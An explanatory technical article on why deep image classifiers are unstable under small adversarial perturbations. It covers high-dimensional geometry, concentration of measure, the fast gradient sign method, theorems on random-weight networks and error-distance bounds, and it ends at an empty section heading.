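# High-dimensional effects in deep learning and the instability of trained models

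## What is instability, and what is different about high-dimensional space?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the function gives the right output on a collection of examples. In image classification, the usual test case, the input is a list of a picture's pixel brightness values and the output is a category, such as a breed of dog. A network can be accurate on pictures outside its training set and still be unstable, meaning that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) gives an example computed with standard software. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on over a million photographs, correctly labels one photograph as a golden retriever. After a change to the pixel values that no person would notice, it labels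 the photograph a cabbage butterfly.

Several proposed explanations for the instability start from the number of dimensions. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image, often more than a hundred thousand, and distance, volume and probability behave differently there than in three dimensions. Some of these differences make learning easier. Researchers disagree about whether others cause the instability.

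### A classifier as a function

The input dimension, d, is how many numbers describe one input. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin treat a classifier as a function F that takes d numbers and returns a score for each category. The predicted category is the one with the largest score. SqueezeNet, for example, returns 1,000 scores. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this does not change which category ranks highest.

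The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are equal. It divides the input space into regions, each assigned to one category. A small change in the right direction can move an input near the boundary into a different category.

The gradient of a score at a given input is a list of d rates, one for each coordinate, giving how fast the score changes as that coordinate changes. A small change in the input changes the score by roughly the sum, over all coordinates, of rate times change. The gradient describes the function only near one input, whereas the Lipschitz constant L covers the whole function. L is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the distance between the outputs to the distance between the inputs. If the leading score exceeds the runner-up by m, no input change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the category. A low L therefore ensures stability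 only if it is low relative to the gaps between the scores.

A deep network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Bastounis and colleagues relate this to the condition number, which numerical analysts use to measure how much a calculation magnifies errors in its input.

### The size of a change

A 28×28 greyscale image, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 coordinates. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072, because each pixel has three numbers. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet photographs, has 150,528. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file divides that range into 255 steps.

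There are two common ways to measure a change to such an image. The ℓ2 size of the change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most dε², so the ℓ2 size is at most ε√d. It reaches that value when every coordinate changes by exactly ε. The table gives this maximum for ε = 8/255, a limit that experimenters often use. It also gives the change to each coordinate when an ℓ2 size of 1 is spread evenly over the image.

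| Image | d | ℓ2 length if every coordinate changes by 8/255 | Change per coordinate if an ℓ2 length of 1 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.88 | 0.036 (9.1 brightness steps) |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.018 (4.6 steps) |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.0026 (0.66 of a step) |

A change of ℓ2 length 1 can alter each coordinate by less than an ordinary image file can record if it is spread evenly over a large photograph, or take a single coordinate from black to full brightness. An ℓ2 limit therefore means little without the image size, and results for small and large images are hard to compare.

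The growth in the third column is also easy to overinterpret, because the space itself grows at the same rate. The distance between opposite corners of the cube of possible images is √d, so a change of 8/255 in every coordinate is always 3.1% of that distance.

### The 2013 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption that a network that generalises well ought to give the same answer everywhere in a small neighbourhood of a correctly classified image. This seemed safe at the time, because a tiny change to a picture does not turn one object into another. To find counterexamples, they took an image x and a wrong category, and looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 length, for which the network assigns x + r to that category, with all brightness values staying between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they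 approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error with respect to the wrong label, using a standard optimisation method (L-BFGS) and adjusting the weight. They named the resulting images adversarial examples, and the change r is now called an adversarial perturbation.

The search succeeded on every network and image tested. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, it produced pictures that look unaltered but that the network labels "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps. On MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64%, but perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise was far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel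 made the digits hardly readable, yet half were still classified correctly. Linear classifiers with no hidden layers also failed, one of them at a distortion of 0.062, so the instability does not require depth.

To test whether the instability was an accident of a particular training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and tested perturbed images on networks that had not been used to make them. A network of a different size, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors of under 3%. The transfer to new training data is weak at the original size but clearly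 above chance at the larger size.

They also computed Lipschitz bounds for each layer of AlexNet. These range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the eight of them multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. This product is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the two are equal only if every layer stretches the same change by its maximum amount. They caution that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, although small ones would rule them out.

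The paper's tentative explanation is that adversarial examples might form pockets of extremely low probability that nevertheless lie near almost every input, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. It acknowledges a lack of deep understanding of how often such pockets occur. Theoretical work on the question continues, judging by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

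### Right angles and equators

In high-dimensional space, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the fixed direction lies along axis 1. The random direction is then a random point x on the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is its first coordinate, x₁. The squared coordinates of x add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which allows almost any angle. At d = 3,072 it is 0.018, and at d = 150,528 it is 0.0026, which is about 0.15 degrees from a right angle.

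Distances become uniform for the same reason. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, describe random vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates. The vectors all have about the same length and nearly all pairs are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras almost any two lie about √2 times that length apart. Nearest-neighbour classification becomes unreliable because a point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest. This is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

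The result about angles can also be read as a statement about where the surface of a sphere is. Call the points with x₁ = 0 the equator. Bastounis and colleagues show with a short argument that most of the sphere lies close to it. Markov's inequality holds that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value a with probability at most its average divided by a. The average of x₁² is 1/d, so the probability that x₁² ≥ a is at most 1/(da). Setting a = 1/√d gives

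P( |x₁| ≥ d^(−1/4) ) ≤ 1/√d.

At d = 150,528, at least 99.7% of the sphere lies within 0.051 of the plane of the equator. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a band of the same width holds about 5% of the surface.

Markov's inequality uses nothing about x₁² except its average, and for that reason gives away a great deal. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, state the sharper bound

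P( |x₁| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2).

For ε = 0.02 and d = 150,528, the Markov argument gives an upper limit of 1.7% on the share of the sphere outside the band, and the exponential bound lowers this limit to less than two parts in ten trillion.

Most of the sphere lies near the equator at right angles to any given axis, not just axis 1. These equators are all different, but a typical point is close to a great many of them at once. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so when d is large, nearly all of the coordinates must be small, and each small coordinate places the point near the equator for that axis.

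The mathematician Paul Lévy found that the effect extends from single coordinates to any function with a limited rate of change. If f has Lipschitz constant L on the unit sphere, the probability that f differs from its median by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2L²)). So when d is large, a function with a small L is almost constant over almost all of the sphere. For a score to differ by about 1 between ordinary points of the unit sphere, its Lipschitz constant must be of order √d, which is around 390 for a large photograph. But on a sphere of radius √d, which is closer to how pixel data grow with dimension, a constant of order 1 is enough.

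These are instances of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all points lie close to any set of substantial probability. If two categories met at an equator, nearly every input would be close to the decision boundary. Several theorems show that concentration leads to instability in this way, under assumptions about how the data are spread.

At most d directions in d-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly so, with cosines up to ε, grows exponentially with d. Gorban and Tyukin give a formula for how many directions can be chosen at random and still be likely to all stay within that limit. By their formula, two trillion random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a 99% chance of all being within 12 degrees of a right angle to one another. Superposition, in which a network stores more features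 than it has dimensions, depends on these extra directions.

### Random points that a plane can single out

A hyperplane is a flat surface that divides a space in two, as a line divides the plane. In the plane, no line can separate a point in the middle of a set from all the others, but in high dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any point from the rest.

Suppose the points are independent and uniformly random in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. For each point x, take the hyperplane through x perpendicular to the line from the centre to x. Another point y lies beyond this hyperplane only if x is inside the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. That ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it fills at most a fraction 2^(−d) of the unit ball. Three million points form about 9 × 10¹² ordered pairs, so in 50 dimensions the probability that y lies beyond x's hyperplane for any pair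 is at most about 9 × 10¹² × 2^(−50), which is under 0.8%. With a probability above 99%, every one of the three million points therefore has a hyperplane that separates it from all the others.

In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved a weaker version that needed 100 dimensions for 2.7 million points. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) improved it. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the set can contain up to √(2δ)·2^(d/2) points with a failure probability of at most δ. At δ = 1%, that allows four points in 10 dimensions, 4.7 million in 50, and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in 100.

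This result is about separating one point at a time from the rest, not about dividing three million points into two groups with arbitrary labels. For arbitrary labels, a separating hyperplane is guaranteed only for up to d + 1 points in general position, which is 51 points in 50 dimensions.

Singling out individual inputs is useful because it lets someone repair a mistake without retraining the network. Gorban and colleagues tested this on a network that detects pedestrians. They recorded 4,096 internal values for each image, compressed these to a smaller number of principal components (the directions in which the values vary most), and added a single artificial neuron to catch 25 randomly chosen false alarms. With more than 87 components, the neuron removed all 25 without harming the network's performance on its training images. With 50 or fewer, the separation was imperfect. As the number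 of false alarms to be removed grew, the neuron gradually began to suppress correct detections as well. The researchers call such benefits of high dimension the blessing of dimensionality, but the same geometry also lets someone who can tamper with a network change its response to one chosen input while leaving its other responses alone.

### Input dimension and intrinsic dimension

All of these calculations assume that the points spread out in all d dimensions. The separation theorems hold for many distributions besides the uniform distribution in a ball. But Gorban and colleagues explain that most versions still require that extreme values not be too common and that no region of relatively small volume hold a large share of the probability. They also cite the mathematician Věra Kůrková's warning that real data are not independent samples from simple distributions. *Stochastic Separability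 of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) also assumes uniformity in its statement of the theorem.

The second condition in particular fits photographs poorly. Setting 150,528 brightness values at random produces coloured static, and practically never a picture of a dog. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and many of the differences between two pictures of the same object come from a few quantities such as position, angle and lighting. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and Higham notes that it may be much less than the nominal dimension.

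Data can have far more coordinates than intrinsic dimensions. In their 2018 review, Gorban and Tyukin cite a set of 62 fluorescence measurements with 520,000 coordinates each. Sixty-two points can span at most 61 dimensions, however many coordinates they have, and the analysis put the intrinsic dimension at 4 or 5. As a rule of thumb, Gorban and Tyukin expect the separation theorems to work for up to about a million points if the data still have 100 or more dimensions after redundant coordinates are removed. They recommend methods designed for low-dimensional data when there are fewer than about 10 dimensions, and say that no method is theoretically justified for the range in between.

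The intrinsic dimension is therefore the one to use when describing the geometry of the data. If images differed along only 40 equally important independent directions, the typical cosine between two such differences would be 0.16, about sixty times the value at d = 150,528, and concentration would be correspondingly weak. An adversarial perturbation, however, can change all 150,528 numbers in an image, including in directions along which the training images hardly vary.

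## How do many tiny changes add up to a large one?

An adversarial perturbation may change each number in an image only slightly, but there are so many numbers that the changes can add up to a large one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this fact to explain why deep networks are unstable. They argued that the networks are too close to linear, and that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

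### The linear account

Take a classifier that computes a single score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and chooses between two categories by the sign of the score. Suppose that someone may change each coordinate of x by at most ε. The largest increase in the score comes from raising every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Coordinate i then contributes ε|w_i|, and the total shift is

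ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε·m·d,

where m is the average absolute weight. The limit on each coordinate is the same however many coordinates there are, but the shift grows with d. In a random change, by contrast, the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

To apply this to a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with a gradient. Let J be the cost, the measure of error that training reduces. Their fast gradient sign method adds

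η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

to the image, which moves every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the cost. A single run of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies all d signs at once. If the cost were exactly linear around the image, no other change within the limit would raise it more. They expected networks to be roughly linear because designers make them so. The popular ReLU unit, for example, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which makes training easier.

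The method worked on every kind of model in the paper. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary MNIST digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units) had an error rate of 89.4% at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87% on altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values.

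On MNIST, these changes are not tiny. An ε of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps, and changing all 784 pixels by that much gives an ℓ2 length of 7. Szegedy and colleagues' slower search had fooled a small MNIST network with changes less than a quarter as long. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the size by arguing that people can still read the digits, because they are almost pure black and white. Their best-known example fits the theory better, although it is a single ImageNet photograph. Its label changed with an ε equal to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

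### Ordinary scores grow too

A shift proportional to d means little until we know how large ordinary scores are, because an ordinary score is also a sum of d terms. Suppose the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, a standard way to set a network's weights before training, and the input coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1. The squared weights add up to about 1, so the standard deviation of the score is about 1 at any d. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The absolute weights therefore add up to about 0.80√d, and the shift is

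0.80·ε·√d.

For ε = 0.01, a hundredth of a coordinate's standard deviation, this gives:

| d | Shift, in standard deviations of the score | Share of inputs whose sign the shift can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 150,528 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, this ε is about half a brightness step.

Larger weights would not change the comparison, since they increase the shift and the ordinary scores by the same factor. The original argument predicts that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension d, but *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrects this to √d by accounting for the way weights shrink as d increases.

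The remaining factor of √d comes from cancellation. In an ordinary input, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so their total grows as √d if the weights stay the same size. In the perturbation, no terms cancel, so the total grows as d.

This argument fails when the differences between categories also add up across pixels. Suppose the average images of two categories lie a distance δ on opposite sides of a midpoint in every pixel, and the sign of each weight matches the direction of the difference in that pixel. The score of each average image is then δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) away from the boundary, and the perturbation moves it by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The ratio of the shift to the distance is ε/δ, which doesn't depend on the dimension d, so a linear classifier can be stable even in a very high-dimensional space. High dimension makes a linear score fragile only when the weights are spread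 over many coordinates whose contributions largely cancel in ordinary inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have such weights.

### Other limits on the change

The same reasoning works for other measures of size. The ℓp size of a vector v, written ‖v‖_p, is (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p), and as p increases it approaches the largest absolute coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ size. For each p ≥ 1, define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality then gives the largest shift that a change of ℓp size at most ε can produce in a linear score with gradient v:

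largest shift = ε‖v‖_q.

Bastounis and colleagues also work out the best change under each limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit (q = 1), every coordinate moves by ε, as in the fast gradient sign method. Under an ℓ2 limit (q = 2), the best change is proportional to the gradient. Under an ℓ1 limit (q = ∞), which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the best change moves only the coordinate with the steepest slope.

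Inverting the rule gives the distance to the decision boundary. If the leading score exceeds a rival by a, and g is the gradient of the difference between them, the smallest ℓp change that makes the two scores equal has size a/‖g‖_q. For a deep network this is a first estimate, since the gradient changes as the input changes.

With the random weights of the previous example, ‖w‖₂ is about 1, so a fixed ℓ2 limit produces a shift that does not grow with d. If the limit rises as ε√d, which keeps the change per pixel constant, the shift grows as √d again. This growth therefore comes from holding the change per pixel fixed and does not depend on choosing ℓ∞. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this scaling for every p because it preserves the ratio between the length of the image and the length of the change.

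### From one layer to many

Each layer of a simple deep network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function such as ReLU to each resulting number. The Jacobian collects the gradients of all the outputs in one matrix. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network whose weight matrices are W₂, …, W_L (counting the input as layer 1) is

D_L W_L · D_(L−1) W_(L−1) · … · D₂ W₂,

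where each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the input in question. Write ‖W‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector. If no slope exceeds K, Bastounis and colleagues show that the Jacobian can stretch a small change by at most

K^(L−1) · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

K, the maximum slope of the activation function, is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for sigmoid. A ReLU network with ten weight matrices that each stretch a vector by at most a factor of 2 can therefore enlarge a change in its input by at most a factor of 1,024.

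If each input coordinate changes by at most ε, the outputs can therefore change by at most ε√d times the product of the layer norms. So for fixed layer norms, the change can grow no faster than √d in a deep network too. But this is only an upper bound, and proving that a network is unstable requires showing that its gradient is large.

### Gradients before and after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated how much a small change to the input can raise the loss of a network that has just received its random starting weights. To a first approximation, the most damaging change raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓJ‖_q, where J is the loss, ε is the size of the change, and q depends on the norm used to measure that size. If the change per pixel is held fixed, this increase is proportional to d, the number of input dimensions, times the typical size of one coordinate of the gradient. The network therefore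 becomes more vulnerable as d grows unless those coordinates shrink at least as fast as 1/d. Under standard initialisation they shrink only as 1/√d, so the increase in loss grows as √d.

The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths of connections from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU on it is off. Standard initialisation gives the weights entering a neuron with k inputs a variance of 2/k, and a ReLU is off about half the time, so on average each connection contributes a factor of 1/k to the squared derivative. These factors add up to 1 over the neuron's k connections, so the squared derivatives for all the pixels add up to a constant, whatever the number and width of the layers. If d pixels contribute equally to that constant, each derivative is about 1/√d.

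The theorem assumes that weights have mean zero, are uncorrelated within a neuron and are independent between layers. It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights, and that no path crosses the same layer twice. The equal sharing also requires every pixel to have the same pattern of connections to the output, which is exactly true of fully connected networks and true of convolutional networks except at the edges of the image. The theorem does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling, which replaces groups of values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller. The theorem is also about the loss, and multiplying all the weights by a constant can change the loss without changing the category the network assigns to any input.

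Weights are no longer random after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Across this range d grows 64-fold and √d eightfold. On held-out images, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability to changes of 0.08% of the pixel range rose with it. Accuracy did not depend on image size. An ordinary image file could not store such small pixel changes, which are a fifth of a brightness step, so the experiment tests the scaling law rather than a practical attack.

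Copying pixels adds no information. A network could average each block of copies and be exactly as stable on the enlarged images as on the originals, so the extra vulnerability in this experiment comes from the networks, not the pictures. Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, reduced the dependence on d. Strong adversarial training removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The dependence also appeared with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs that the researchers shrank instead of enlarging. During ordinary training, gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on the test images, where they scaled with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network may return towards its initial behaviour away from its training examples.

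### Why random networks are unstable

There are also theorems about the sign of the score for networks with random weights. In the linear case, the score is w·x, where w is a random weight vector and x is a fixed input. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√d, so |w·x| is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where ‖·‖ is now Euclidean length. Moving x a distance t directly against w lowers the score by t‖w‖, so a positive score reaches zero after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. At d = 150,528, that is 0.26% of the length of x. No other direction lowers the score as fast, so this is about the shortest move that brings it to zero.

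A nonlinear score f behaves in the same way if its gradient stays steady for long enough. The proof sketch in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- the score at x is at most a in absolute value;
- the gradient at x has a length of at least C;
- within a distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

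The gradient then has a length of at least 2C/3 everywhere in that ball. If the score starts positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance 2a/C lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to make it negative. When the input coordinates are of order 1, neither a nor C depends on d, and ‖x‖ is about √d. The move is therefore again about 1/√d of the length of the input.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a theorem of this kind for ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. When ReLUs switch off, the next layer's weight matrix in effect loses the matching columns. A random matrix that greatly reduces the dimension can lose a large share of its columns and still produce outputs in every direction. The gradient therefore cannot become short near x, and following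 it flips the sign of the output. They also tested networks of two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most of the 1,000 images. The theorem does not cover these networks, because their weights are not random and their hidden layers do not get narrower.

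*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) dropped the requirement that layers shrink and proved that the gradient is nearly constant in a large ball around x, so a single step is enough. It still excluded networks with some layers exponentially wider than others, which left open whether extremely wide networks were more stable. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed that limit. Its proof needs f to be nearly linear only along the gradient. This is hard to show because the gradient depends on the random weights, but it depends on them only through a few combinations, so the proof can hold those fixed and treat the rest of the weights as freshly drawn.

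Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) handles them by using a symmetry. Suppose each position in the input holds c numbers. Applying the same rotation to the numbers at every position does not change the probability distribution of the random network's outputs. If c is even and the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), then the network gives a positive score to half of the rotated versions of x and a negative score to the other half (ignoring scores of exactly zero). By concentration of measure, nearly every rotated version is close to one with the opposite sign. This proves that an adversarial example exists but does not show how to find it, and the distance to it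 depends mainly on c.

The 2026 theorem reduces the distance to about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the full input dimension, for inputs with few coordinates near zero. A single gradient step achieves the flip with probability at least 95%. The main difficulty in the proof was to bound how much a random convolution can stretch its input. A Fourier decomposition splits the convolution into small blocks that act separately, so standard results on random matrices apply to each block.

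| Theorem | Layers | Activation | Conditions on size | Length of change relative to x | Way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | ReLU | Fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors | Many small gradient steps |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | ReLU | Fixed depth, no exponential gaps in width | 1/√d | One gradient step |
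| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Almost any | Fixed depth, widths that grow without an upper limit | 1/√d, times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional | Odd, or ReLU at fixed depth | No upper limit on width | 1/√c at worst | None |
| *Most Convolutional Networks* | Convolutional | Smooth, which excludes ReLU | Fixed depth, limited growth in width | 1/√d | One gradient step |

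The theorems about convolutional networks fit ordinary photographs less well than one might expect. A colour image has only c = 3 channels, so a distance of ‖x‖/√c is more than half the norm of the image. The 2026 theorem also requires c to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is 10.8 for a 224×224 image, and the theorem does not give the constant, so three channels may be too few.

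Depth also matters. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu reply that such a network gives every input the same sign. They expect that a very deep random network that assigns each sign to a fair share of inputs would still have adversarial examples, but that its score would be less smooth, so a single gradient step would be less likely to find them.

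Bastounis and colleagues call the random-weight setting somewhat artificial. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so flipping the sign of its output does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The theorems show that these networks start out sensitive to small changes, and training would have to remove that sensitivity. Daniely and Schacham note that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some stable classifier exists. They consider this the important case because people recognise images without being fooled by such changes.

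### How linear is a trained network?

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from an image to the version that the fast gradient sign method produces crosses many of these regions, significantly more than paths in random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account.

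The large number of linear regions rules out the literal version of the linear explanation, in which the original and altered images share one linear piece. But the number of regions is a poor measure of curvature. Crossing into a new region switches a neuron on or off, and in a wide network this may hardly change the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues' argument allows the gradient of a ReLU network to jump at every crossing, as long as the total change along the path is small compared with the gradient itself. They proved that the change is this small for random weights, but they leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

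Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide some evidence that many tiny changes do add up over short distances. They trained convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, using several methods and many strengths of protection. They then attacked the networks with repeated gradient steps, which, unlike a single step, can follow a curved function. The average size of a network's gradient almost completely determined its vulnerability, whichever method had trained it. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, a fiftieth of the change that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST.

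## Does high-dimensional geometry make instability inevitable?

Other theorems make assumptions about the data instead of assuming random weights, so they apply to every classifier, trained or not. They show that if inputs are spread widely enough in a high-dimensional space, then for any classifier that makes some errors, almost every input is close to one it misclassifies. If photographs met that condition, a network could be stable only if it made almost no errors, however it was designed or trained.

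### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and the classifier has to tell which. A sphere of radius 1.15 separates the two classes perfectly. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

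The search for errors started from random points on the inner sphere and took repeated gradient steps that raised the network's loss, putting the point back on the sphere after each step. The altered point always belongs to the inner class, so any change in the network's answer is a real mistake. The average distance to a mistake was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors below 100 dimensions, although this does not prove that there were none.

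A simpler network shows how such errors can stay hidden. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the input coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data it learned such values. With a million training points, well over half of the α's ended up outside the range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has no large coordinates, so the sum averages over all 500 α's, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. Only a point that leans unusually far towards the wrong axes reveals the problem. Gilmer and colleagues also started one network from correct values. Within 1,000 training steps it had errors again, because training lowers the average loss and does not directly count mistakes.

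### How far away can the errors be?

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that, for a given μ, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, x₁ > h.

For large d, the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The cap then has share μ when h = −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d. Since a typical point is near the equator, it has to travel about h to reach the cap. For any model, therefore,

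average distance to the nearest error ≤ about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d.

For μ = 0.001 and d = 500, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −3.09 and the bound is 3.09/22.4, or 0.14, a tenth of the typical distance between two random points. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the average distance to a cap covering the same share of the surface would be about 1.3.

| d | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
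| 500 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| 150,528 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 0.013 |

Reducing a model's error rate increases the distance to its errors only slowly. To double that distance from 0.14 to 0.28 at d = 500, the model must cut its error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the bound. The networks' errors are therefore about as far from ordinary points as their error rates allow. On this task, a network can become much more stable only by making fewer errors. But high dimension does not make errors inevitable, since a perfect classifier exists and the ellipsoid network learned one.

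### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The bound for the sphere concerns actual classification errors, but other theorems define an adversarial example differently, which affects what they prove. Let f(x) be the category that a classifier predicts for x, c(x) the true category, and x′ the changed input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions from earlier work by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody.

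| Definition | Condition | Can a perfect classifier have such examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Yes |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes |

A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 separates the two spheres perfectly. If we move a point on the inner sphere outwards by 0.3, it lands on the outer sphere, so its true category changes and the prediction correctly changes too. The new point is an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition.

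A theorem about error regions therefore applies only to classifiers that already make mistakes. Theorems that use the other two definitions also cover perfect classifiers, but some of the examples they guarantee may truly belong to another category. In experiments on photographs, the definitions nearly coincide because the classifier is usually right about the original picture and the changes are too small to turn one object into another.

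### Any concentrated space

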